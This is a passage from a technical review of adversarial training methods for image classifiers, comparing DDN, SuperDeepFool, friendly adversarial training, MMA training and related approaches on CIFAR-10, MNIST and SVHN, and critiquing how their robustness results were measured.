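DDN training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to 67.6% at an L2 limit of 0.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack alone, which was not used in training, left accuracy at 67.9%, so the network's robustness was not limited to the training attack. Rony and colleagues also entered their methods in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers could not inspect the models, and came third for robust models.

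Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later attacked several public models at the same limit, which gives a rough check on the CIFAR-10 figure. One of the models, probably the DDN network, had 89.05% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 66.4% under AutoAttack and to 62.5% under their own variant of AutoAttack. If it is the DDN network, stronger attacks remove some of its reported robustness but leave most of it.

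### The choice of norm

The advantage over the networks of Mądry and colleagues is harder to interpret, because those networks were trained for L∞ changes, while DDN training used L2, the norm in which Rony and colleagues ran the test. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy of 87.3% matches that of the network trained with a limit of 8/255.

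An L2 attack can change a few values by more than an L∞ limit allows. For example, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values changes each by 0.05, well above the L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). Any even spread over fewer than about 250 values exceeds that limit. On MNIST, an L2 change of 1.5 exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.3 if it is spread evenly over fewer than 25 pixels. The test therefore exposed the L∞ networks to changes that their training had excluded.

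DDN's gains of 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.9 points on MNIST therefore reflect both the choice of norm and the placement of the examples. The two CIFAR-10 networks also had somewhat different architectures. Rony and colleagues used 100 attack iterations per training step, while Mądry and colleagues used seven, and only the DDN network had a long period of clean training first. These differences could favour either method, and the results give no way to subtract their effects.

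A fair comparison would require training the same network with PGD under an L2 limit, from the same starting weights and for the same number of epochs. The limit should also be tuned separately for each method, because the best training limit for an attack that stops at the boundary may be too large for one that always uses the whole limit. Rony and colleagues trained with limits of 1 and 2.4 but tested at smaller limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

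### Training with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network with SuperDeepFool and compared it with the DDN network. Both are 28-layer wide residual networks, and both methods use L2 minimum-norm examples, so this comparison avoids the mismatch of norms. The SuperDeepFool network had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, and the DDN network had 89.0%.

They measured the average length of successful perturbations with five attacks.

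| Attack used for measurement | DDN-trained network: mean (median) | SuperDeepFool-trained network: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.86 (0.73) | 1.09 (1.02) |
| FAB | 0.92 (0.75) | 1.12 (1.03) |
| FMN | 1.47 (1.43) | 1.48 (1.43) |
| ALMA | 0.84 (0.71) | 1.17 (1.06) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.81 (0.73) | 1.06 (1.01) |

ALMA is another iterative minimum-norm attack. Four of the five attacks needed perturbations that were on average 22% to 39% longer on the SuperDeepFool-trained network than on the other network. The fifth, FMN, needed perturbations of almost the same length on both, but these were much longer than those from the other attacks, so FMN gave a poor estimate of the margin here. SuperDeepFool found the shortest perturbations on average even on the network trained against it, which suggests that the network did not learn to resist only that attack.

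Yet under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5, the SuperDeepFool-trained network was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate. The medians help explain why, since at least half of the images on both networks already needed a perturbation longer than 0.5. Increasing that distance further does not change robust accuracy at 0.5, and most of the increase was probably in images that would have passed the test anyway.

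The training limits support the same conclusion. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues allowed perturbations up to 2.6, compared with 1 for the DDN network. For an image with a margin of 1.5, SuperDeepFool could reach the boundary, while the DDN example had to stop 0.5 short of it and would have had a lower loss. The larger limit therefore gave images with large margins more influence on training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also fine-tuned for 60 epochs, twice as long as Rony and colleagues, so the longer perturbations may not be due to a more accurate attack.

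Against L∞ changes of 8/255, the gain under AutoAttack was much larger, at 8.4 points, even though both networks had been trained on L2 examples. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also found that the scores of the SuperDeepFool-trained network curved less as the input changed. Curvature, scaled by the size of the gradient, was 74.0 for an ordinary network, 4.3 for the DDN-trained one and 1.7 for the SuperDeepFool-trained one. Lower curvature should make an attack based on linear steps more accurate, and may partly explain why at most six iterations of SuperDeepFool were enough in training, though the experiment does not test this.

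None of this compares minimum-norm examples with PGD examples. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose the DDN network as their baseline because it had proved more robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which was trained for L∞. The same mismatch therefore applies if one reads the result of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues as evidence that minimum-norm training beats PGD training.

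### Generating boundary examples directly

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, trained a second network to produce images near the boundary instead of searching from each training image. They started with a trained classifier and a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They penalised the generator when the classifier's probabilities for an image were far from uniform. They then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images and generated ones, labelling each generated image with the class that the generator was meant to produce.

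With two classes, uniform probabilities mean that the image lies on the boundary. With ten, the penalty is lowest when all ten classes tie, but at an ordinary boundary point only two do. If two classes each have probability 0.49 and the other eight have 0.0025 each, the image is on the boundary, but its penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution) is 2.63. If one class has probability 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, the penalty is only 0.45, although one class is clearly ahead. A low penalty is therefore a poor guide to how close an image is to the boundary.

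Sun and colleagues reported very high robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 8 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 23.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 76.2% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% |

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. In the table, the distilled network scored 75.1% against PGD but 0.0% against Carlini-Wagner, so a high score against PGD is not enough to show robustness. Gradient attacks can fail because the gradients have become useless, even when adversarial examples are close by.

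The Boundary Conditional GAN results show similar warning signs. Accuracy barely changed when Sun and colleagues tripled the FGSM limit from 0.01 to 0.03. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally lengthens its perturbation until it succeeds, so 80.7% accuracy under this attack suggests that the search failed or that the perturbation's length was limited. On MNIST, the attack also left Sun and colleagues' PGD-trained network with 96.4% accuracy, whereas the full search by Rony and colleagues had succeeded on every image for the PGD-trained MNIST network they tested. Sun and colleagues probably ran a much weaker version of the attack.

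They also estimated the average smallest perturbation that changes the label. The estimate was 2.00 for their CIFAR-10 network and 0.41 for the PGD-trained one, but it was 1.84 for the distilled network, which Carlini-Wagner defeated completely. The estimate therefore cannot distinguish a robust network from one that only makes small adversarial perturbations harder to find. They did not design an attack specifically for their defence, so the figures are weak evidence of robustness.

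Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, created training examples near a boundary between classes in the classifier's internal features. They fitted a support vector machine to the features from one of the classifier's later layers. A support vector machine separates two classes with the linear boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They moved the features at right angles to this boundary, trained a generator to turn the altered features back into images, and fine-tuned the classifier on these images with the original labels.

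The distance to that internal boundary may differ from the distance in image space. The generator reproduces images imperfectly, and the classifier sometimes labels the new image differently from the altered features. Zhou and colleagues point out that large movements produce digits that people find ambiguous. Training on these digits with their original labels may teach the network the wrong answer.

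On MNIST, the method raised accuracy on PGD examples from 0.6% to 9.44%. The retrained network therefore still misclassified more than 90% of these examples, although Zhou and colleagues had made them by attacking the original network. Their Carlini-Wagner examples hardly tested robustness, since the original network already classified 98.14% of them correctly. The researchers also used 500 images from the MNIST test set to generate training examples, which makes the small reported gain in clean accuracy on that set unreliable.

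A revised method, *LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022), had the best average rank across clean and adversarial tests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The main tests again used examples made without access to the retrained networks. On stored AutoAttack examples, accuracy was 62.0% for LADDER, 54.6% for the original network and 73.2% for one retrained on PGD examples. On stored PGD examples, LADDER scored 16.8%, slightly below the original network's 17.2%. The average rank gives clean accuracy and each attack equal weight, so a method can rank first overall even if it does worse than the original network on one attack.

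LADDER includes one useful test of whether direction matters. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the direction towards the internal boundary with a random one, accuracy fell on clean images and on all six sets of adversarial images. The drop was 8.1 points on the AutoAttack examples but only 0.4 on the PGD ones. So moving towards the boundary seems to produce better training images than moving at random, though a random direction is a much weaker baseline than PGD.

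### Whether minimal examples are enough

Training on examples that only just cross the boundary can make a network robust, and the clearest evidence is DDN training. It recomputes the examples as the boundary moves, and a CIFAR-10 network trained this way resisted several strong attacks that reduced an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

The evidence that examples just across the boundary are better for training than PGD examples is much weaker. The largest reported gains come from comparisons between models trained for different norms, and the two L2 minimum-norm methods differ by less than one point under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.5. Rozsa and colleagues found that a small overshoot helped, but only on stored examples. Even DDN training leaves many examples short of the boundary, because it limits the perturbation size.

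## Can a training example lie too far past the boundary?

When an image's margin is smaller than ε, DDN stops its example at the boundary, while PGD continues to distance ε. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that this extra distance is harmful. (This is not the Zhang group that designed TRADES.) In their account, the later PGD steps can move an altered image of a ship so far past the boundary that it lies among images of planes. The network then has to learn the label "ship" at that point and "plane" all around it. Fitting both requires a more complicated boundary, and a network that fails to form one makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

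Zhang and colleagues call this cross-over mixture. Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD soon after the label changes.

### The lowest loss among misclassified points

Standard adversarial training looks for the highest loss within ε. Friendly training looks for the lowest loss among the points that the network misclassifies with some confidence:

minimise L(x′, y) over x′ within ε of x, subject to L(x′, y) − min over j of L(x′, j) ≥ ρ

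The subtracted term is the loss for the most probable label, so ρ sets how far a wrong label must outscore the true one. With cross-entropy, the difference between the two losses equals the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The condition therefore requires a logit margin of −ρ or lower, and ρ has the same role as κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. If no point within ε meets the condition, friendly training uses the point with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does.

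In the linear example with an L2 limit of 1 and ρ = 1, the nearest friendly example lies 0.6 from (1, 1), which is 0.2 past the boundary, and has a loss of 1.31. PGD continues to a distance of 1, where the loss is 3.05. Unlike a minimum-norm attack, the friendly objective does not penalize the length of the perturbation, so on a deep network a friendly example could lie at the edge of the allowed region and still have a logit margin close to zero.

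### Early-stopped PGD

Zhang and colleagues approximate this objective with a small change to PGD. The algorithm has a maximum number of steps, K, and an allowance of extra steps, τ. Starting from the clean image, it repeats the following until it has taken K steps:

1. Check the predicted label. If it is wrong and no extra steps remain, return the current point.
2. If the label is wrong and extra steps remain, reduce the allowance by one.
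3. Take an ordinary PGD step and project the result back into the allowed region.

With ε = 1 and steps of 0.25, the label in the linear example changes at a distance of 0.5. Early-stopped PGD stops at 0.5 if τ = 0, at 0.75 if τ = 1, and at the limit of 1 if τ = 2. Setting τ = K always gives ordinary PGD.

Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but the first is a distance between images and the second is a difference of scores. As with κ, converting between them depends on the network's slope, so the same τ can correspond to different confidence levels on different networks, and on the same network at different times.

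Stopping early makes no difference to an image whose margin exceeds ε, because PGD never finds a wrong label. If the network already misclassifies an image, the algorithm with τ = 0 returns it unaltered, so friendly training includes ordinary training on every clean error. DDN training does nearly the same. This could raise clean accuracy by itself, whether or not class mixing is a problem, and varying τ changes both the training on clean errors and the amount of class mixing.

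Early-stopped PGD also saves computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image grew during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. As the network became more robust, the attack needed more steps to change its prediction. Friendly training therefore moves, without a schedule, towards standard PGD training. Sitawarin and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of early stopping in 2020.

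### What the risk bound proves

Zhang and colleagues support their objective with an upper bound on the robust error:

robust error ≤ E[L(x, y)] + E[L*(x′, y)]

If the network misclassifies any point within ε, L* is ρ plus the lowest loss among those misclassified points. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss within ε. The bound holds for any non-negative loss that is at least 1 wherever the network is wrong. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is only 0.69 on a two-class boundary, so it has to be divided by log 2 to meet this condition.

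An image counts towards the robust error if the network misclassifies any point within ε of it. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the lowest of these losses is enough to bound the error from above. The second term is a valid bound on its own, because the clean image lies within ε and clean errors are therefore already covered. This suits the algorithm, which trains only on the altered images. For small ρ, the bound is also tighter than one that uses the highest loss.

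A tighter bound is not necessarily a better training objective. The tightest bound is the robust error, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The theorem compares losses for a fixed network, so it does not show which objective trains a more robust network, or whether class mixing is harmful. The theorem also requires the true lowest or highest loss within ε, which early-stopped PGD is not guaranteed to find.

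### Mixing in the hidden layers

Zhang and colleagues looked for class mixing inside the network because they expected it might not be visible in the images. They trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, then ran it on adversarial examples from 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031. They projected the seventh layer's outputs onto two dimensions. Clean birds and deer formed separate groups. Running all 20 steps of PGD mixed the groups heavily, while stopping at the first wrong label left them mostly separate. The plots looked similar for neighbouring layers, for a second projection method and for three classes in a wide residual network.

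These plots are weaker evidence than they look. If a network confidently labels an altered bird "deer", its last layers must represent the bird much like a deer. Full PGD searches for confident errors and early-stopped PGD avoids them, so the stopping rules alone would produce some difference in how much the classes mix. The networks had also been trained on clean examples first, which leaves margins small, so PGD can go far past the boundary. The plots do not show how much mixing remains after many epochs of adversarial training, or whether it causes the loss of clean accuracy.

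### Varying the number of extra steps

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training the small network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with values of τ from 0 to 10. The training attack took at most ten steps of 0.007, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They repeated each run five times and tested the finished networks with FGSM, PGD with three different step counts, and a Carlini-Wagner attack.

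Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend values from 0 to 3. Stopping at the first wrong label did not give the best robustness, so some distance past the boundary seems to help.

The sweep covers a narrower range of positions than one might expect from the values of τ, because perturbations can reach the limit of about 0.031 in five steps of 0.007 in a constant direction. Even an image that starts out misclassified can reach the limit with τ = 5, and one that crosses the boundary at the third step needs only τ = 2. At higher values, the extra PGD steps mainly search for a higher loss at about the same perturbation length. This may partly explain the plateau in robust accuracy.

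### Training with larger limits

If training examples do more harm the further they lie past the boundary, the harm should grow with the training perturbation limit. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with L∞ limits from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested them mainly at 8/255. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the training limit passed about 0.06. On SVHN, the drop came above about 0.03. Friendly adversarial training kept higher clean accuracy throughout, and its lead widened as the limit grew.

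Early stopping does not make every large limit safe. Friendly training with τ = 3 also got worse on CIFAR-10 above a limit of 0.09. The step size in this experiment was a tenth of the limit, so at 0.09 the three extra steps could add 0.027, nearly as much as the usual limit of 8/255. This fits the idea that overshoot is harmful. But above about 0.075, both kinds of training did poorly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between that attack and PGD training.

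Another explanation for the collapse is that a large ε may be harmful mainly at the start of training, while the network is still weak. Ding and colleagues avoided a similar collapse at 24/255, about 0.094, by raising ε gradually from zero, without stopping the attack at the boundary. Friendly training also helps at that stage, because its early perturbations are short.

### The main results and their baseline

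Zhang and colleagues then trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They took the figures for competing methods from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which proposed dynamic training. The comparison also includes the method from *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018). All tests use an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner column is for the version of that attack that uses PGD within the limit.

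| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (quoted) | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum (quoted) | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic (quoted) | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, limit 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, limit 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the same training limit of 8/255, friendly training's gain over standard training was in clean accuracy, which was 2.0 points higher. Its accuracy under PGD was only 0.3 points higher, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of ±0.41 that Zhang and colleagues give for their own figure. Under Carlini-Wagner, the two methods were equally accurate.

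Even that gain is uncertain, because the figures for the standard network match those that Mądry and colleagues first published for their own network, which Wang and colleagues and then Zhang and colleagues repeated. None of these groups trained the standard and friendly networks side by side with the same schedule, and a difference in schedule could account for two points of clean accuracy.

The network trained at 16/255 gains four points under PGD at about the same clean accuracy, but the table has no standard network trained at that limit. The result therefore does not separate the benefit of stopping early from the benefit of choosing a better limit. In the ResNet-18 experiment, standard training began to fail near 16/255 (about 0.063), which supports the claim that friendly training can use larger limits.

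Adding early stopping to TRADES produced a similar trade-off. With the stronger of two penalty weights, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. With a training limit of 16/255, the early-stopping version reached 84.39% clean accuracy and 57.12% under PGD. The figures for standard TRADES are again quoted. The two methods differ in more than the stopping rule, because the friendly version, as Zhang and colleagues write it, computes the cross-entropy term on the altered image instead of the clean one.

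Later work treats friendly training mainly as a way to improve clean accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025), which trained it from scratch as a baseline, groups it with methods aimed at natural generalisation.

### Weak attacks first

Zhang and colleagues also describe friendly training as a curriculum, in which the network learns from easy examples before hard ones. The two earlier curriculum methods make the attack stronger over time, but neither starts with examples near the boundary.

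Cai and colleagues measure attack strength by the number of PGD steps. Training begins with clean images, then uses one-step PGD, then two-step, and so on up to seven steps for CIFAR-10. It moves to the next stage when accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. The step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so even one-step PGD can move each pixel value by the full ε. Later PGD stages search more thoroughly for a high loss, but the maximum perturbation size is the same in every PGD stage.

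In their main result, the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood every attack in their test rose from 46.18% to 69.27% with the better of two networks. The following figures from their breakdown show where the gain came from, but they are for the other network, a ResNet-50.

| Training | Accuracy under the strongest attack on each image |
|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 45.39% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% |
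| Curriculum with mixed batches | 2.85% |
| Curriculum with rounded inputs | 62.78% |
| All three | 65.93% |

Mixed batches contain examples from all the earlier lessons. Rounding reduces each pixel value to four bits, or 16 levels, before the network receives it. Without rounding, the curriculum was worse than standard training. Rounding can stop a gradient attack from finding adversarial examples, because a rounded value does not change when the input moves slightly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken rounding as a defence on its own. The large gain is therefore poor evidence that starting with weak attacks helps.

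Wang and colleagues measure instead how completely the attack has maximised the loss. For an L∞ limit, their criterion is

c(x′) = ε‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, ∇L(x′)⟩

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit if the slope stayed the same. A value of zero means that a first-order attack has nothing left to gain. Dynamic training stops PGD on each image once c falls to a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10.

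This criterion does not measure distance to the boundary. In the linear example with an L∞ limit of 0.5, c is 0.42 at the clean image, rises to 0.75 on the boundary and falls to zero at the limit. An example on either side of the boundary can have a low c.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network with FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs, then used PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. FGSM moves pixel values by the full ε, so the early examples were weaker even though their perturbations were no smaller. The benefit of starting with weaker examples may therefore have little to do with overshooting the boundary.

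Wang and colleagues' comparison on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network is better controlled than the one in the main table, because they trained all the networks themselves. Standard adversarial training reached 66.31% clean accuracy and 40.02% under 20-step PGD. Dynamic training reached 72.17% and 42.40%, and the curriculum of Cai and colleagues reached 72.40% and 40.12%. Starting with easier examples therefore improved clean accuracy by about six points in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the late stages of training matter most for robustness, and that by then the attack should maximise the loss as fully as it can. This partly conflicts with stopping the attack early throughout training, although friendly training does take more steps as the network improves.

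### Margins larger than necessary

Moving the boundary too far can also lower clean accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training enlarges margins along certain adversarial directions more than is warranted, and they argue that this reduces clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same margin growth, calls it a partial cause of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and uses a second network as a teacher to moderate it.

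Early stopping does not directly prevent friendly training from enlarging an image's margin when it already exceeds ε. Training still uses the image's highest-loss point within ε, and lowering the loss there can push the boundary further out. This does not improve robust accuracy at ε and may shrink a neighbouring class's region.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, helper-based adversarial training, adds helper examples with deliberately wrong labels. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.4 and a helper example lies at a distance of 1 in the same direction, labelled as the class on the far side. The loss at the helper example stays low only while the boundary is less than 1 from the image. Ordinary adversarial examples push the boundary away from the image, and the helper limits how far it goes. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably better clean accuracy without losing robustness. *Improving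 Adversarial Robustness* describes the method as TRADES with one more term in the penalty.

Friendly training avoids using points far past the boundary with their original label, while helper-based training adds such points with a different label. Both assume that the original label stops being useful at some distance.

### The distance at which labels conflict

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, tried to calculate that distance from the data alone. For each training image and each other class, they took the image's nearest neighbours from that class, as many as the image has pixel values. They then found the weighted average of those neighbours closest to the image. The smallest such distance in the dataset is R*, their proposed upper limit on useful perturbations.

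For CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578 in L2. Half the distance between the closest two training images of different classes is 1.375, so averages of neighbours can lie much closer to an image than any single neighbour does. On MNIST, where the digits are better separated, R* is 1.654, while half the smallest distance between classes is only 1.199.

Changing 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length just above R*, which is 0.578. Changing all of them by that amount gives a length of 1.74, three times R*. Treating R* as a strict limit would therefore rule out most L∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including training that clearly works. Such training can work partly because a perturbation longer than R* conflicts with another class only if it leads towards that class. An L∞ attack also might not be able to reach the conflicting point, since some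 colour values might have to change by more than 8/255.

R* is also a minimum over the entire dataset. Of about 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 training image and another class, only 132 had an average of neighbours that lay within 1.375 of the image. When Kienitz and colleagues looked at some of these averages, most were heavily blurred and showed no recognisable object, so any label for them is doubtful, including the original.

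To test the effect on training, they added a larger set of 26,608 averages to the CIFAR-10 training data. Each average was closer to its image than half the distance to the nearest single neighbour. Accuracy on clean test images fell when the averages had the original image's label. It rose when they had the neighbours' label, which is consistent with the idea behind helper examples. On SVHN, however, accuracy fell with either label.

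The effect on robustness was mixed. Adding the averages with their original labels raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0% and also raised it under the other three kinds of random noise. Accuracy fell under five of seven other distortions, such as defocus blur and fog. The experiment shows that distant points with doubtful labels can reduce clean accuracy. It does not show that robust accuracy drops once ε passes R*, because Kienitz and colleagues did not run adversarial training above and below R* in this experiment.

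Robust networks already tend to give such points the original image's label. On the 132 closest averages, four adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks did so in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the same designs after ordinary training.

The networks trained with DDN and SuperDeepFool kept high clean accuracy even though the attacks' L2 limits were well above R*, but those attacks use the whole limit only on images with large margins. The distance at which labels start to conflict also differs from image to image, so a single limit cannot match it across the whole dataset.

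## Should each training example get its own perturbation size or weight?

Standard adversarial training uses the same limit ε for every image and weights every image equally in the loss. Because margins vary so much, some researchers give each image its own perturbation size, which changes where the altered image lies. Others keep the altered image that PGD produces and change how much it counts in the loss.

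Changing an example's perturbation size has a different effect from changing its weight, as a linear classifier shows. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of the logit margin with respect to w and b is the altered input x′ followed by a 1. Reweighting multiplies this gradient by a number, so it changes the size of the image's contribution to the update but not its direction. In the running example, PGD with ε = 1 ends at (0.4, 0.2). Moving x′ from there to the boundary point (0.76, 0.68) changes the direction, and it also changes the cross-entropy weight from 0.95 to 0.5. A method that adjusts perturbation sizes therefore also reweights the images.

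### How MMA training finds a size for each image

The theorems behind MMA training favour examples at the nearest boundary point. Ding and colleagues turn them into an objective with a cap, d_max, on the margins worth enlarging:

minimise Σ max(0, d_max − dᵢ) over correctly classified images + β · Σ L(xⱼ, yⱼ) over misclassified images

Here dᵢ is the margin of image i, and β balances the two sums. Once an image's margin exceeds d_max, its term is zero, so enlarging that margin further does not reduce the loss.

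To estimate the margin, the method stores a length εᵢ for every training image and updates it each time the image comes up:

1. Run PGD with the limit εᵢ and keep the direction of the resulting perturbation.
2. If the network now misclassifies the image, search along that direction between zero and the current length. If it does not, search outwards, up to 1.05 times the cap.
3. Halve the search interval ten times to locate the boundary, and store the length found there as the new εᵢ.
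4. If this length is below the cap, train on the example at the boundary. Otherwise, leave the example out.

In the linear example, suppose the stored length is 1. PGD reaches (0.4, 0.2), which is misclassified, so the search moves inwards and tries lengths of 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.375. After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.001 wide, and the stored length becomes 0.4. If an update then moves the boundary to 0.42, PGD with a limit of 0.4 fails, and the next search moves outwards.

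The search corrects the length of the perturbation but not its direction. PGD searches for the highest loss at distance εᵢ, which may lie in a different direction from the nearest boundary point. The two directions agree when εᵢ equals the margin, because the highest loss within εᵢ is then at the nearest boundary point. Storing the length helps because, as long as a margin changes slowly between epochs, each estimate gives PGD a better starting limit for the next.

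PGD and the search both use the soft boundary instead of the real one. Misclassified images skip the attack and enter training unaltered.

### Why MMA training needs a clean loss

The first version of the method did not train on clean copies of correctly classified images. Ding and colleagues found that this made the loss very flat around the images. They took 50 training and 50 test images, ran PGD at 8/255, and kept the perturbations that failed to change the label. They measured the loss at nine points between each clean image and its altered version. The loss rose much less from the clean image to the altered one than for a PGD-trained network.

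PGD has little gradient to follow where the loss is flat, so it may search in a poor direction. In MMA training, this makes the margin look larger than it is, and images whose estimated margin exceeds the cap are left out of the adversarial part of training. Ding and colleagues therefore gave one third of the weight to the clean loss on all images and two thirds to the original objective. This lowers the loss at the clean images and steepens the slope around them.

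They checked the effect by attacking each network with PGD examples made using its own gradients and with examples made against other networks. With a cap of 32/255 and no added clean loss, accuracy at 8/255 was 53.70% under attacks using the network's own gradients but 46.31% when the reused examples were included. The 7.39-point gap means that PGD on the network's own gradients missed adversarial examples within the 8/255 limit. Adding the clean loss reduced the gap to 3.02 points.

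More training on clean images also lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%, but robustness improved enough to raise the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight perturbation limits from 28.36% to 29.39%. Ding and colleagues attribute both changes to the steeper loss, which allows stronger attacks during training and so shifts the emphasis towards robustness. The clean loss therefore affects where the method places its adversarial examples.

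In MMA training, a misclassified image has a total weight of 1, all of it on the clean image. A correctly classified image with a margin below the cap also has a total weight of 1, with one third on the clean image and two thirds on its boundary version. If the margin is above the cap, the image has only the one third on its clean version. MMA training therefore gives more weight to images with small margins, and it also gives them smaller perturbations.

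### MMA training against fixed limits and ensembles

Ding and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with several caps and compared them with PGD training at several fixed limits. They counted an image as robust only if it withstood all 320 attacks, ten using the network's own gradients and 310 coming from the other networks in the comparison. The last column averages robust accuracy over eight L∞ limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

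| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 20.03% |
| PGD, limit 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 23.21% |
| PGD, limit 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.83% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 19.15% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 21.65% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 22.51% |
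| Ensemble of PGD networks | 87.38% | 46.95% | 15.10% | 20.69% |
| Ensemble, limit raised gradually | 76.73% | 48.21% | 22.14% | 23.62% |

At a test limit of 8/255, the best MMA network was only 0.7 points more robust than the PGD network trained for that limit, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. At 16/255, MMA's gain over the same PGD network was 6.6 points. A PGD network trained at 16/255 was more robust than MMA at that limit, but its clean accuracy was 15.5 points below that of the MMA network with the largest cap.

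In this table, MMA training's main advantage is that its setting is easier to choose. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas raising the PGD limit from 8/255 to 24/255 produced a network that did little better than guessing. A large cap does little harm because each example's perturbation still stops at that example's own boundary. With a fixed limit, every image uses the larger perturbation.

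Each ensemble takes a majority vote among networks trained at different limits. The ensemble of ordinary PGD networks leaves out those trained at 24/255 and above. A single network trained with MMA at the largest cap had higher average robust accuracy than this ensemble. The ensemble whose members started with a small limit was more robust on average than the MMA network, but its clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower. Ding and colleagues warn that their attacks on ensembles may have been too weak, so the true robust accuracy of both ensembles could be lower.

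They also tested a downloaded TRADES network, which had 84.92% clean accuracy and 52.92% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of the best MMA network, at almost the same clean accuracy, although MMA training was slightly ahead at limits of 16/255 and above. Others had trained the TRADES network, so the gap does not measure the effect of the loss function alone.

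The way Ding and colleagues selected networks may have favoured MMA training. For every method, they kept the version with the largest average margin on held-out images. MMA training is designed to increase this margin directly, while PGD training at 8/255 is meant to perform well at one distance. Later tests were also less favourable to MMA training, which scored nine points below PGD training under AutoAttack in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

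Ding and colleagues found that MMA training made networks about as robust as DDN training did under L2 limits. When the boundary is beyond the limit, DDN training as Rony and colleagues describe it still uses the image with a shortened perturbation, while MMA training leaves the altered image out. The similar results suggest that this difference matters little on the networks tested, though the training schedules and network sizes also differed.

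### Raising or lowering the limit in steps

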